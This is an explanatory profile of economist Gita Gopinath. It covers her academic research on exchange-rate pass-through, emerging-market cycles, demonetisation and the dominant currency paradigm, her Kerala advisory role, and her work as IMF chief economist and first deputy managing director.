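# Gita Gopinath: her career at Harvard and the IMF, and how she came to work on AI

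## What did Gopinath study and do before she joined the IMF?

Gita Gopinath is an international macroeconomist who studies how trade, lending and exchange rates tie national economies together. She was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from 2019 to 2022 and its first deputy managing director, the second-highest official, from 2022 to 2025. She is now a professor at Harvard. According to *Gita Gopinath on Trade, Currencies, and Economic Transformation*, a September 2026 interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, she is also launching a Global Economics Lab there.

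The IMF is an organization of 191 countries. It monitors their economies, which it calls surveillance, and lends to governments that have run short of foreign currency, usually on condition that they change some policies.

Much of Gopinath's research is about whether sellers change their prices when exchange rates move. An exchange rate is the price of one currency in another. If a dollar costs 80 rupees, a $1,000 machine costs an Indian buyer 80,000 rupees. If the rupee weakens to 88 per dollar, the same machine costs 88,000 rupees, provided the seller doesn't change the dollar price.

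A country needs foreign currency to pay for imports and service its foreign debt. It gets this currency from exports, workers abroad who send money home, and foreign lenders and investors, and its central bank keeps a reserve in case these sources fall short. In a balance of payments crisis, so little foreign currency comes in that the reserve runs down until the country can no longer make these payments. A falling currency makes the crisis worse because each dollar of debt then costs more in local money.

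### From Delhi to Harvard

India went through such a crisis while Gopinath was an undergraduate. In *A Change of Focus*, a Harvard Department of Economics interview from after her return to the university, she said she became excited about economics in those years. She said she chose international economics because India's trouble "was a balance of payments crisis, closely tied to its international exposure." She was recalling this more than thirty years later, but her first papers, on lending booms, fire sales and default, fit her account well.

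Gopinath studied economics at Lady Shri Ram College, part of the University of Delhi, from 1989 to 1992 and came first in the university. She then earned master's degrees from the Delhi School of Economics in 1994 and the University of Washington in 1996, and a doctorate from Princeton in 2001. These dates come from her April 2018 CV. Her advisers at Princeton were Kenneth Rogoff, who became the IMF's chief economist in 2001; Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, who succeeded her as the IMF's chief economist in 2022.

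She was an assistant professor at the University of Chicago's business school from 2001 to 2005, where she taught MBA students about emerging financial markets. She moved to Harvard as an assistant professor in 2005, and became an associate professor in 2009, a full professor in 2010, and the John Zwaanstra Professor of International Studies and of Economics in 2015. By 2018 she had supervised fifteen doctoral students, several of whom became her co-authors, and was co-editing the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal.

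The labour economist Claudia Goldin became the first woman to get tenure in Harvard's economics department in 1990, according to Berlin's *Breaking Ground and Exploring New Fields*, a profile published that year in the student newspaper. AAPSS's *About Claudia Goldin* also says she was the first. Gopinath became a full professor, the rank that carries tenure at Harvard, twenty years later, so the outlets that have called her the first are wrong. The Hindu called her the third, which is more plausible, though the same article wrongly says she earned her doctorate at Harvard.

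### Two early results

Business cycles in emerging economies differ from those in small rich ones. Consumption swings more than income, though one would expect families to keep their spending steadier. The current account (roughly, what a country earns abroad minus what it spends there) worsens in booms and improves in slumps. Foreign capital also sometimes stops arriving abruptly, which economists call a sudden stop. In *Emerging Market Business Cycles*, Aguiar and Gopinath (2007) argued that one standard model could account for both groups of countries if they face different kinds of shocks. On their account, the trend rate of growth itself keeps shifting in emerging markets, perhaps because governments there change policy regime so often.

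A hypothetical household shows why that matters. It can borrow and save at 5 percent interest and wants to spend the same amount every year. When its income changes, its yearly spending changes by *r*/(1 + *r*) times the present value of the income change, where *r* is the interest rate.

- Income rises by 10 for one year only. The household can spend 0.05/1.05 × 10, or about 0.5 more a year, so it saves 9.5 of the windfall.
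- Income rises by 10 this year and will be 20 higher in every later year. The household can now spend 0.05/1.05 × (10 + 20/0.05), or about 19.5 more a year, starting at once. It borrows the missing 9.5.

The same reasoning applies to a country. When shocks to income are temporary, consumption is steadier than income and the country runs a surplus in booms. When the shocks are to growth, consumption rises by more than income in good times and the country borrows abroad. If growth then falls short of expectations, people cut spending by more than their income has fallen and the borrowing ends abruptly, which looks a lot like a sudden stop.

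Aguiar and Gopinath used people's behaviour to infer whether a rise in productivity would last, since this can't be observed directly. If consumption jumps and net exports fall, they reasoned, people must expect the gain to be permanent. This suggested that shocks to the productivity trend were the main source of fluctuations in emerging markets, which explains their paper's subtitle, "The Cycle Is the Trend".

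The inference is open to question because people may also spend more when foreign credit gets cheap. In *Real Business Cycles in Emerging Countries*, García-Cicco, Pancrazi and Uribe used more than a century of Argentine and Mexican data and found that a model driven by lasting productivity shocks fit poorly. When they added financial frictions and shocks to the interest premium that a country pays, the model fit very well and the lasting shocks hardly mattered. The long span of data is an advantage because a few decades contain few changes of trend to learn from. The mechanism in the 2007 paper is sound, but it is much less certain that it is the main cause.

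The second result is about prices. Since the 1960s, models of open economies had assumed that the prices of traded goods are sticky, meaning they stay fixed for months while costs and exchange rates move. Hardly anyone had measured this at the border before Gopinath and Rigobon (2006) did so in *Sticky Borders*, using unpublished records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2008. Every month, the bureau asks importers and exporters about some 20,000 narrowly defined goods, such as a girl's Mary Jane shoe of a given brand with a Velcro strap.

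For each good, Gopinath and Rigobon computed how often the price changed. They took the median within each narrow product class, then the median across classes weighted by trade. They converted this frequency into a duration, so a price that changes in 9 percent of months lasts about eleven months. They excluded sales between branches of one company, where the price may be only an accounting entry, and corrected for goods that left the market without ever changing price. The typical import price lasted 10.6 months and the typical export price 12.8. Other methods of counting gave durations from 11 to 16 months. Durations varied much more across goods, from 1.2 months for commodities that trade on an exchange to 14.2 for branded and other differentiated products.

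Because of the anthrax attacks of 2001, the bureau could receive no mail for two months, so its staff phoned firms instead. The frequency of price changes barely moved, which suggests that firms had not simply been copying the previous month's figure onto the form.

About 90 percent of US imports and 97 percent of exports were priced in dollars. Theorists had usually assumed either that all exporters price in their own currency or that all price in the customer's. Neither assumption fit the United States, because its exporters priced in their own currency while its foreign suppliers priced in the customer's. This observation later led to the dominant currency paradigm, Gopinath's best-known theory.

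Exchange-rate pass-through is the percentage change in a price that follows a one percent change in an exchange rate. For US imports it was only 22 percent, even among goods whose price had just changed. So if the dollar lost 10 percent, a foreign supplier revising its price would raise it by about 2.2 percent. Even when a foreign currency fell by 15 percent or more in a month, the share of goods from that country with a new price stayed close to its usual 20 percent.

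Sticky prices matter less if contracts also fix quantities, and Gopinath and Rigobon had only indirect evidence on whether they did. Firms reported no link between the price and the quantity ordered for roughly 90 percent of goods, but that was also the default answer on the survey.

### Adviser to a Communist-led state

In July 2016 Gopinath was appointed honorary economic adviser to Pinarayi Vijayan, the chief minister of Kerala, the south Indian state where her family has its roots. Vijayan's party, the Communist Party of India (Marxist), led the governing coalition. The post carried the rank of principal secretary, a senior grade in the civil service. Dhanuraj and Mathew, who defended her on the website of the Indian think tank CPPR, noted that it was unpaid. In Madhyamam's *Honoured and humbled by appointment, says Gita Gopinath*, she said she would remain a full-time professor at Harvard.

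The left objected almost immediately. The Hindu reported that critics saw her as a supporter of two national governments' market reforms. She had publicly backed the deregulation of fuel prices and a land bill, both of which the party had fought. In Onmanorama's *Kerala will reject Gita Gopinath's neo-liberal policies*, the Marxist economist Prabhat Patnaik warned the state government against falling into the "trap" of new development strategies. V. S. Achuthanandan, Vijayan's predecessor and a founding member of the party, wrote to its Politburo to complain. In *Why is CPI(M) in Kerala Scared of Gita Gopinath and Neoliberalism?*, the Congress politician Shashi Tharoor remarked with some amusement that the Politburo had merely decided to "note" the appointment.

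Vijayan responded, in remarks carried by NDTV, by asking what was wrong with seeking a leading economist's views and using whichever of them the government wanted. In Onmanorama's *I'm politically very naive, says Pinarayi's economic adviser Gita Gopinath*, Gopinath similarly described herself as a technocrat whose input the state could take or discard. On Malayalam television, she said more sharply that "neoliberal" has no good definition and is "mostly used when you are angry with somebody". HuffPost India's *Why Kerala's CPM Is Suddenly Amnesic About Its Pet-Phrase 'Neoliberalism'* (2016) pointed out that her new employer had been among the word's heaviest users.

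There is little public record of what she advised. In the Onmanorama interview, she said that Kerala should repair its infrastructure and make it easier to do business, to attract investment. She worried about its high unemployment and its dependence on money from Keralites working in the Middle East, where low oil prices would lead to job losses. She also wanted better care for the old and for people with chronic disease. In January 2018, with the state short of money, she voiced concern about its extensive welfare spending, which set off another row with the Communists in the coalition, according to the right-leaning magazine Swarajya. She made these remarks to journalists. Her current CV lists the post but no report written for it, and it is hard to point to a Kerala policy that came from her.

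### The demonetisation study

Her most substantial work on India from these years concerns the national government's 2016 demonetization. At 8:15 pm on 8 November, the prime minister announced on television that the 500 and 1,000 rupee notes, 86 percent of the currency by value, would cease to be legal tender at midnight. The stated aims were to combat untaxed money, corruption and forgery. People could deposit the old notes at a bank, but the presses could not print replacements fast enough, and usable cash fell by 75 percent overnight. Interest rates hardly moved. This gave economists a rare natural experiment, because in many modern models only the interest rate matters, not the quantity of cash.

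Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, in *Cash and the Economy*, set out to measure the damage. (The colleagues were Prachi Mishra and Abhinav Narayanan, the latter at India's central bank.) National figures would not do: other things happened that autumn, and quarterly GDP does not directly measure the informal sector, which has about 81 percent of India's jobs and runs on cash. So they compared districts. New notes reach commercial banks through some 4,000 "currency chests", and the central bank's daily records of these chests allowed a measure of the shock in each district:

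*Z* = (new notes + small notes) / (cancelled notes + small notes)

In December 2016 the median district had 42 percent of its former cash, while a district at the 90th percentile had 70 percent. Comparing districts is valid only if the central bank did not steer notes towards places that were already doing well or badly. Such steering is less likely because very few officials knew of the plan beforehand and nobody knew exactly where the old notes were. Districts with large and small shocks had also followed parallel trends before November.

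Chodorow-Reich and colleagues then regressed the change in each outcome on the logarithm of *Z*. They measured activity, including informal work, with a household survey of about 110,000 adults a month and satellite readings of each district's brightness at night. Employment growth differed by about 4 percent between a district at the 10th percentile of the shock and one at the 90th. Night lights differed by 14 percent, or about 4 percent of output under an earlier estimate that output changes by 0.3 percent for each 1 percent change in light. Card and e-wallet payments rose most where cash was scarcest, which a simple slump in demand would not easily explain.

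The district estimates add up to a fall in national activity of at least 3 percent in November and December, compared with what would otherwise have happened. Because October was normal, this lowered growth for the quarter by at least 2 percentage points. The estimate is a lower bound in their model because a district short of cash also buys less from its neighbours, which reduces activity in the districts it is compared with. The effect faded within a few months.

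The two measures agree closely, which is the best reason to believe the figure, but each has a weakness. The employment result loses its statistical significance when every district counts equally instead of in proportion to the number of people surveyed. The 0.3 comes from annual and longer-run comparisons across 188 countries, and may not apply to a two-month cash shortage. The estimate covers only the effects of the cash shortage. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues left open whether demonetisation brought later gains in tax collection or digital payment, which their method could not have detected. Gopinath did her part of the work at Harvard, but when the journal put the article online in September 2019, she had been at the IMF for just over eight months.

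## What is the dominant currency paradigm, and how well does it hold up?

"Sticky Borders" showed that US exporters and foreign firms exporting to the US mostly set prices in dollars. Much trade that doesn't involve the US is also priced in dollars. Gopinath and Stein (2020) note in *Banking, Trade, and the Making of a Dominant Currency* that Turkey buys only 6 percent of its imports from the US, yet 60 percent of its imports are priced in dollars. Across 43 countries, the dollar's share in import pricing was about 4.7 times the US share in imports. For the euro, the multiple was only 1.2.

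Gopinath and several co-authors developed the dominant currency paradigm, a theory about the invoicing currency, which is the currency in which a seller sets a price. According to the theory, firms price most traded goods in a few currencies, above all the dollar, and this changes the effects of exchange rates.

### Three assumptions about prices

In the early 1960s, Robert Mundell and Marcus Fleming developed the model that most economists still learn first. In the model, exporters keep their prices fixed for a while in their own currency. If the rupee falls, Indian goods become cheaper abroad and foreign goods become more expensive in India, so India exports more and imports less. This is a large part of the classic case for letting currencies float.

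Around 2000, other theorists pointed out that the same good often sells at different prices in different countries. They assumed that exporters fix prices in the customer's currency. Under this assumption, a fall in the rupee doesn't change the prices buyers pay or the volume of trade, but Indian exporters earn more rupees per sale.

*Dominant Currency Paradigm* (Gopinath, Boz and colleagues, 2020) replaced both assumptions. Exporters in its model set prices in a dominant currency, usually the dollar, and change them rarely. They also use imported inputs and try to keep their prices close to their rivals'. Because of these last two features, a firm changes its dollar price little even when it gets the chance to revise it. When the rupee falls, for example, an Indian shirtmaker's wage bill shrinks in dollar terms, but its imported cloth costs as many dollars as before, and its wish to stay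 close to competitors' prices limits how much it gains from undercutting them.

The table gives the short-run predictions for a country other than the US whose currency falls by 10 percent against all others while overall demand stays the same. The terms of trade are import prices divided by export prices, both in the same currency. The percentages are approximate.

| Exporters fix prices in | Import prices at home | Export prices for foreign buyers | Terms of trade | Imports | Exports |
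|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| their own currency | +10% | −10% | +10% | fall | rise |
| the customer's currency | 0 | 0 | −10% | unchanged | unchanged |
| dollars | +10% | 0 | 0 | fall | unchanged |

All three rows come from one equation. Let *a* be the share of a country's imports from some partner with prices in the partner's currency, and *b* the share with dollar prices. The rest have prices in the importer's own currency. While prices stay fixed, the average import price changes by

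Δ*p* = *a* Δ*e* + *b* Δ*d*

where Δ*e* is the percentage rise in the cost of the partner's currency and Δ*d* the percentage rise in the cost of a dollar. The quantity bought changes by −*σ*Δ*p*, where *σ* measures how strongly buyers respond to price.

Suppose an Indian firm buys a Thai good priced at 100 dollars. A dollar costs 80 rupees or 32 baht, so a baht costs 2.50 rupees and the good costs 8,000 rupees.

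- The rupee falls against the baht alone, to 2.75. A dollar still costs 80 rupees, so the good still costs 8,000. If the Thai firm had fixed its price at 3,200 baht, the Indian buyer would now pay 8,800.
- The rupee falls against the dollar, to 88, while a baht still costs 2.50. The good now costs 8,800 rupees. With a fixed baht price, it would have stayed at 8,000.

In the second case, the baht must also have fallen, to 35.2 to the dollar. Thai goods become more expensive in India, and Indian goods become more expensive in Thailand, even though the exchange rate between the two currencies hasn't changed. A strong dollar should therefore reduce trade between countries that have little to do with the United States, which neither of the older assumptions implies.

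### What the trade data show

Gopinath and colleagues tested the theory on annual customs records from 1992 to 2015, for more than 2,500 country pairs that account for 91 percent of world trade. They left out commodities. Customs records contain values and quantities but no prices, so the researchers divided value by quantity for each product. The resulting average also changes when buyers switch to a more expensive model. To limit this problem, they dropped the products whose averages varied most, and found that their US series tracked the Bureau of Labor Statistics' import prices fairly well.

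The terms of trade barely moved with exchange rates. When one currency fell by 1 percent against another, they changed by 0.037 percent, where the older assumptions imply 1 or −1. An even mix of the two older kinds of pricing would also give a figure near zero, however, so the stronger test is one that includes the dollar:

Δ*p* = *λ* + *δ* + *β* Δ*e* + *γ* Δ*d* + controls + error

*λ* is a constant for each country pair, and *δ* is a constant for each year. The equation controls for changes in the exporting country's producer prices and includes two years of lags for both exchange rates. The year constants matter because the dollar tends to rise in global crises. They absorb whatever is common to all countries in a year, leaving only the differences between currencies.

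Adding the dollar term lowers *β* from 0.76 to 0.16, and the coefficient on the dollar term, *γ*, is 0.78. Without that term, the estimate of *β* would look like good support for Mundell and Fleming. The gap between the two coefficients is smaller when large trade flows are given more weight, with *β* at 0.34 and *γ* at 0.58.

The dollar's effect also rises with the share of a country's imports priced in dollars. The trade-weighted estimates imply a *γ* of about 0.22 for Switzerland, where 13 percent of imports are priced in dollars, and 0.79 for Argentina, where 88 percent are. This is perhaps the most persuasive result in the article, since it is hard to see why the effect would rise with dollar invoicing if invoicing didn't matter.

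Import quantities respond much less than prices. A 1 percent fall in a country's currency against the dollar is associated with a 0.19 percent drop in imports in the same year, compared with only 0.03 percent for the same fall against the trading partner's currency. US imports hardly react, as expected for a country that pays in its own currency. These figures are less reliable than the price results because a country with a falling currency may also be in a slump and buying less of everything, and Gopinath and colleagues call them predictive relationships.

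That caution also applies to their best-known estimate, that a 1 percent rise in the dollar against all other currencies predicts a 0.6 percent fall, within a year, in trade among countries other than the United States. They could not use year constants, which would have absorbed a general rise in the dollar, so they controlled for measures of the world business cycle instead. The result held when they added the Swiss franc and the yen, which investors also buy when they are afraid. Some of the 0.6 percent may still reflect bad times that both lift the dollar and depress trade.

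*Dominant Currency Paradigm: A Review* (Gopinath and Itskhoki, 2021), written for the Handbook of International Economics, lists the dollar's causal effect on global trade among the questions that need more work. It also describes an attempt by Ma, Schmidt-Eisenlohr and Zhang to estimate that effect using only the dollar movements that US housing activity predicts. They found a larger effect, with a 1 percent rise in the dollar cutting imports by 1.5 percent in countries that use dollar prices for everything. The method assumes that US housing activity affects trade between other countries only through the dollar, which is plausible but hard to prove.

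Data on individual firms point the same way. Colombian exporters set 98 percent of their prices in dollars. When the dollar rose against the peso, the peso prices of exports to dollar-using countries immediately rose 84 percent as much. After two years, they had risen 56 percent as much. Exports to those countries did not rise measurably, while imports from them fell. When Gopinath and colleagues removed imported inputs and the influence of rivals' prices from their model, its predicted one-year pass-through into export prices dropped from 65 percent, which matches the data, to 30 percent. So sticky dollar prices alone cannot fully explain what Colombian firms did.

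Chen, Chung and Novy found that short-run pass-through into British import prices had looked low, at 18 percent, because economists had used the wrong exchange rates. It was 44 percent when they used the exchange rate for the currency in which each good was priced.

### Why one currency wins

Gopinath and Stein looked to banking to explain why the dollar is dominant. A family or firm that will soon buy imports priced in dollars wants savings that are sure to cover them, and only a dollar deposit does that. The more imports are priced in dollars, the more dollar deposits people want.

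Local banks can supply these deposits, but most of their borrowers earn local money. Suppose a dollar costs one peso today and could cost 1.5 pesos at worst next year. A bank whose loans will bring in at least 150 pesos can safely promise its depositors 150 pesos, but only 100 dollars. In general,

*E* × (dollar deposits) + (peso deposits) ≤ (lowest possible income from loans)

where *E* is the highest price that a dollar might reach. Because dollar promises use up more of this limit, banks will make them only if they can pay less interest on them. Heavy demand for safe dollars therefore makes dollar borrowing cheap, an advantage that economists call the dollar's "exorbitant privilege".

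Cheap dollar loans, in turn, give exporters a reason to price in dollars, since predictable dollar income lets them borrow more dollars safely. Their customers abroad then face more dollar prices and want more dollar deposits, which pushes the dollar interest rate down further. Gopinath and Stein showed that this loop can produce a single dominant currency even if the United States and the euro area are identical. When foreign demand for safe assets is low, neither currency dominates, and when it is very high, both can. For a range of demand in between, the only stable outcome is one dominant currency.

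The model doesn't determine which currency will become dominant, so Gopinath and Stein used history to explain the dollar's position. Before 1999 the euro did not exist, and the German economy was about a fifth the size of the American one, so the dollar had no serious rival. It then kept its lead. On this view, the economy of the euro area or China might have to become much larger than that of the United States before its currency replaced the dollar.

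Britain's experience fits the paradigm reasonably well. The US economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s, but the pound dominated trade until the First World War and lost its lead between 1914 and 1924. By then the Federal Reserve was deliberately subsidizing trade credit in dollars. *Dynamics of the Currency Composition of Central Bank Reserves* (2026) gives network effects as a reason why a currency can stay dominant long after its economy has lost the lead. *Trade Networks and the Rise of a Dominant Currency* (2025) presents a related model in which a change in who trades with whom can cause a sudden switch to another currency, though China's renminbi is still used very little in world payments.

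The direct evidence for the loop is thinner than the evidence on prices. Gopinath and Stein found that countries with more dollar-priced imports also have banks with more dollar liabilities. *Trade Invoicing, Bank Funding, and Central Bank Reserve Holdings* (Gopinath and Stein, 2018) reports a similar link to central banks' dollar reserves. Both correlations would also appear if something else, such as a policy of keeping the currency stable against the dollar, drove all three. In the model, exporters choose dollars only because borrowing is cheaper, but they clearly have other reasons too.

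### Firms choose their currency

The 2020 article mostly treats the invoicing currency as given, which is the theory's most contestable assumption. Suppose a firm sets prices in dollars because its costs and its rivals' prices are already stable in dollars. Its choice of currency would then result from that stability rather than cause it, and making the firm invoice in rupees might change little.

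In theory, a firm should fix its price in the currency in which its ideal price moves least. It should prefer the dollar to its own currency if its ideal price, measured in its own currency, rises by more than half a percent for every 1 percent rise in the dollar. Gopinath, Itskhoki and Rigobon found in 2010 that firms exporting to the United States behave roughly this way. Among goods whose price had just changed, exchange-rate pass-through was 24 percent for those priced in dollars and 92 percent for those priced in other currencies. If firms had picked their currency at random, the two figures should have been about the same.

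Gopinath and colleagues answered that their predictions hold either way, because imported inputs and rivals' prices are the very things that lead firms to choose the dollar. That saves the predictions, but it doesn't show that invoicing itself has an effect. Two later studies that Gopinath and Itskhoki review come closer to showing this:

- Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings compared Belgian exporters that were alike in size and use of imported inputs but invoiced in different currencies. Their prices moved apart when exchange rates changed, and the gap closed as firms revised their prices. Quantities followed with a delay.
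- Auer, Burstein and Lein studied the Swiss franc's surprise jump of about 14 percent in 2015. Within two quarters, shop prices of imports fell by roughly 7 percentage points more in product categories invoiced in foreign currency than in those invoiced in francs. Shoppers also shifted more of their spending to imports in the foreign-currency categories.

The Swiss case is especially useful because few firms can have expected that jump when they chose their currency. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the invoicing currency itself matters, but only while prices stay fixed.

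Treating firms' choice of currency as given is a more serious problem for questions about the far future, such as what would happen if the dollar lost its place. Gopinath and Itskhoki accept this and point to a model by Mukhin in which firms choose freely and dollar pricing still emerges, if economies are very open and rivals' prices matter moderately. In that model, firms switch to the customer's currency if rivals' prices matter a great deal, and use their own if economies are fairly closed.

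### The euro, and the longer run

The dollar is not dominant everywhere. European countries outside the euro area price about 55 percent of their exports in euros and 34 percent in dollars, on average. The euro's share is 38 percent in North Africa, while the dollar's is 97 percent in Latin America. For Poland or Morocco, the exchange rate with the euro may matter at least as much as the one with the dollar. This fits a theory that allows for more than one dominant currency, but it means that summarizing the theory as being about the dollar alone is too simple.

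A bigger limitation is that the paradigm fits the first year after a currency falls better than it fits later years. In a 2020 IMF paper, Adler, Gopinath and their colleagues estimated that imports drop noticeably within a year while exports barely change, as the theory predicts. Within three years, exports have risen about as much as imports have fallen, which is closer to what the older Mundell-Fleming model predicts. That model is therefore still a fair guide over several years for many countries, though the difference between the import and export responses lasts longer when small, dollar-dependent economies get more weight in the estimates.

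In an older rival theory, the Salter-Swan model, a small country sells at world prices it can't influence. Its terms of trade are stable too, but its exporters can sell as much as they like at those prices, so a weaker currency should raise exports quickly. Gopinath and Itskhoki think the model fits some commodity producers but few others, because most countries' exports don't respond that fast.

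Dollar pricing makes a floating exchange rate less useful. A central bank has one interest rate but faces two sets of sticky prices, domestic prices in local currency and export prices in dollars. Letting the currency fall doesn't change the dollar prices, so it can't quickly win customers abroad. Gopinath and Itskhoki conclude that the central bank should still stabilize domestic producer prices and let the currency float, but should expect less benefit from floating. Capital controls don't fix the export problem either, though they may help when financial markets also work badly, a case Gopinath took up at the IMF in the Integrated Policy Framework.

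Gopinath and colleagues simulated three equal economies, one of which had the dominant currency, as the United States does. When that country's interest rate rose by a quarter of a percentage point, trade between the other two fell by 0.83 percent. The same rise in one of the other countries left trade between its two partners almost unchanged.

### Who pays a tariff?

Stable dollar prices also affect who bears the cost of US tariffs. If a foreign supplier charges 100 dollars for a good and keeps that price when the dollar falls 10 percent, the American importer still pays 100, so exchange-rate pass-through is zero. If the supplier instead keeps its price when the United States imposes a 10 percent tariff, the importer pays 110, and the American side bears the whole tariff.

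With Alberto Cavallo, Brent Neiman and Jenny Tang, Gopinath studied the tariffs of the first Trump administration in *Tariff Passthrough at the Border and at the Store* (2021). At the border, pass-through was much higher for tariffs than for exchange rates, and Chinese exporters lowered their dollar prices very little. Prices in US shops rose less than import costs, which suggests that retailers accepted thinner margins. Sticky prices can explain the difference between tariffs and exchange rates in the first months, but they explain less of it later, because a supplier that is free to revise its price should treat a 10 percent tariff much like a 10 percent fall in the dollar.

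Gopinath and Neiman returned to the subject in *The Incidence of Tariffs* (2026), about the US tariffs of 2025. The statutory rate is the one set by law, while the actual rate is the duty collected as a share of import value. If half of all imports were exempt from a 20 percent tariff, for example, the actual rate would be 10 percent. On her website, Gopinath reports that actual rates in 2025 were much lower than statutory ones, and that the cost fell mainly on US importers.

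## What did she do in her two posts at the IMF?

Christine Lagarde, then the IMF's managing director, named Gopinath chief economist on 1 October 2018 (IMF, 2018). Gopinath took over from Maurice Obstfeld in January 2019 and was the first woman in the post. The chief economist heads the Research Department, advises the managing director and is responsible for the World Economic Outlook, the IMF's regular report with forecasts for the world economy. The chief economist has no power to lend, because loans need the approval of the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries.

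Harvard had extended her leave by a year so that she could serve three years as chief economist. On 19 October 2021 the IMF (2021) announced that she would return to the university in January. Six weeks later it announced that she would stay and become first deputy managing director. In the Bloomberg report *IMF Chief Economist Gita Gopinath to take over*, Martin (2021) called this a surprise.

American politics may have helped Gopinath become first deputy managing director. The United States traditionally nominates the first deputy, according to Asia Business Daily's *Katz, U.S. Treasury Chief of Staff, Nominated as IMF's Second-in-Command*, and Gopinath is a US citizen. The outgoing deputy, Geoffrey Okamoto, had come from the first Trump administration's Treasury, and Central Banking's *IMF proposes Gita Gopinath for first deputy MD post* gave the change of US government as one likely reason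 for the move.

Kristalina Georgieva, who had succeeded Lagarde, also redefined the job of first deputy managing director. The IMF (2021) said the first deputy would lead its surveillance and oversee its research and main publications, so Gopinath kept authority over much of her old work. According to her CV, she also oversaw large loan programmes and represented the IMF at the G7 and G20. She held the post from 21 January 2022 to 31 August 2025.

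### Growth forecasts and the inflation miss

In April 2020, with much of the world in lockdown, Gopinath presented a forecast that the world economy would shrink by 3 percent that year. Three months earlier, the IMF had expected growth of 3.3 percent. Her article on the forecast, *The Great Lockdown* (IMF, 2020), described the worst recession since the Great Depression. A year later, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2021) estimated that the economy had shrunk by 3.3 percent in 2020.

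| Growth in 2020, percent | Forecast of April 2020 | Estimate of April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| World | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Advanced economies | −6.1 | −4.7 |
| Emerging and developing economies | −1.0 | −2.2 |

The forecast for the world was very close, but partly because the IMF overestimated the fall in output in rich countries and underestimated it elsewhere. The IMF also assumed that the pandemic would fade in the second half of 2020, and Gopinath warned that output could fall by another 3 percent if it didn't. The pandemic didn't fade, but output still fell by roughly the amount first forecast. In June 2020 the IMF cut its forecast to −4.9 percent, which was much too low.

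The inflation forecasts of 2021 were far less accurate. That October the IMF projected that inflation would probably return to its pre-pandemic level by mid-2022. It expected inflation in advanced economies to peak at 3.6 percent in late 2021 and then fall to about 2 percent, according to BusinessLIVE's *IMF expects inflation to remain elevated until mid-2022* (2021). The IMF also warned that price rises might last longer. It forecast that inflation in those economies would average 2.3 percent in 2022, the NZ Herald (2021) reported. The actual figure was about 7.3 percent. In the United States, inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022.

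The IMF's inflation forecasts went wrong before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised food and energy prices. Koch and Noureldin (2023) reviewed the errors from inside the IMF's Research Department in *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*. Actual inflation in 2021 exceeded the January forecast by an average of 1.7 percentage points worldwide, compared with an average error of −0.1 from 2010 to 2019. The IMF also revised its forecasts too slowly. If news justifies raising a forecast by two points, a forecaster should raise it by two at once, not by one now and one next quarter.

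To look for causes, Koch and Noureldin started from a standard equation:

inflation = expected inflation − *φ* × slack + supply shocks

Slack is the economy's idle labour and capacity, and *φ* measures how strongly it holds prices down. They found little sign that expected inflation had shifted much, so they looked at the other terms. Demand had recovered faster than forecasters expected and had strained supply chains. Households had switched spending from services to goods, and employers in several countries were short of workers. These explanations concern core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, so an energy shock alone can't account for the forecasting error.

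Much of this was clear only in hindsight, but governments had announced their stimulus packages in 2020. Advanced economies with larger packages tended to have larger forecast errors in 2021. This suggests that forecasters neglected information they already had, though the correlation depends mainly on Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. In *How We Missed the Recent Inflation Surge* (2023), a shorter version for the IMF's magazine, Koch and Noureldin argued that misjudging the limits on supply had mattered more than misjudging the stimulus.

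Central banks and private forecasters made the same mistake, but Gopinath was in charge of these forecasts throughout 2021, and they are the weakest part of her record as chief economist.

### The plan to end the pandemic

In May 2021, when vaccines were plentiful in rich countries and scarce elsewhere, Gopinath and the IMF economist Ruchir Agarwal published *A Proposal to End the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Agarwal and Gopinath, 2021). It set out a plan to vaccinate at least 40 percent of every country's population by the end of that year and 60 percent by mid-2022. They projected that without new measures, coverage at the end of 2021 would be 72 percent in high-income countries but only 26 percent in a group of 91 poorer ones.

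The plan would cost about $50 billion, of which $35 billion should come as grants. About $30 billion would pay for tests, treatments, public health measures and preparations for vaccination. Another $8 billion would expand vaccine production in case new variants made extra doses necessary. At least $4 billion would go to COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries. Rich countries would also donate about a billion surplus doses and stop restricting exports of vaccines and raw materials.

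Agarwal and Gopinath put the benefit at $9 trillion by 2025, with over 40 percent of it going to advanced economies, and suggested that this might be the "highest-return public investment ever". The comparison favours the plan, because the $9 trillion came from an IMF scenario in which the world did better on every front against the virus, and nobody could know how much of that success another $50 billion would buy. Still, 2 percent of the claimed benefit would have been $180 billion, so the case for spending the money is strong even if the estimate was much too high.

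The heads of the IMF, the World Bank, the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization formed a task force around the plan. Its first statement, *Joint Statement on First Meeting of Task Force on COVID-19 Vaccines* (World Bank, 2021), described the task force as a "war room" for tracking deliveries and removing obstacles. The task force could press governments and manufacturers to act but could not compel them.

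At the end of 2021, 86 of 206 countries were below the 40 percent vaccination target, according to Bloomberg's *Almost Half the World Trails IMF Vaccine Targets to End Pandemic* (2022). The IMF had meanwhile raised the mid-2022 target from 60 to 70 percent, and about 130 countries missed it, according to the IMF's update of the plan, *A Proposal to End the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022).

*Seven Finance and Trade Lessons from COVID-19 for Future Pandemics* (Agarwal and Gopinath, 2022) first blames late funding for COVAX's delays. COVAX didn't raise $10 billion until June 2021, when richer buyers were already ahead of it in the queue. By early 2022, supply was no longer the main obstacle. Some countries were deferring or refusing deliveries because their clinics couldn't use the doses or too few people wanted them. The 2021 plan made some provision for this problem, but budgeted only about $6 billion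 for preparing deliveries and encouraging people to get vaccinated. In *Avoiding Trillion-Dollar Delays*, Agarwal has since proposed a credit line agreed in advance, so that poorer countries can order as soon as a pandemic starts.

### When should a country resist the market?

Because so many exports are priced in dollars, a falling currency helps a country less than older textbook theory predicted, and it can do harm if the country has debts in dollars. At the IMF, Gopinath helped create the Integrated Policy Framework, a method for deciding when a country should rely on its interest rate and a floating currency, and when it should add currency intervention, financial regulation or capital controls. Intervention here means selling dollars from the central bank's reserves to support the country's own currency, and capital controls are taxes or limits on money crossing the border.

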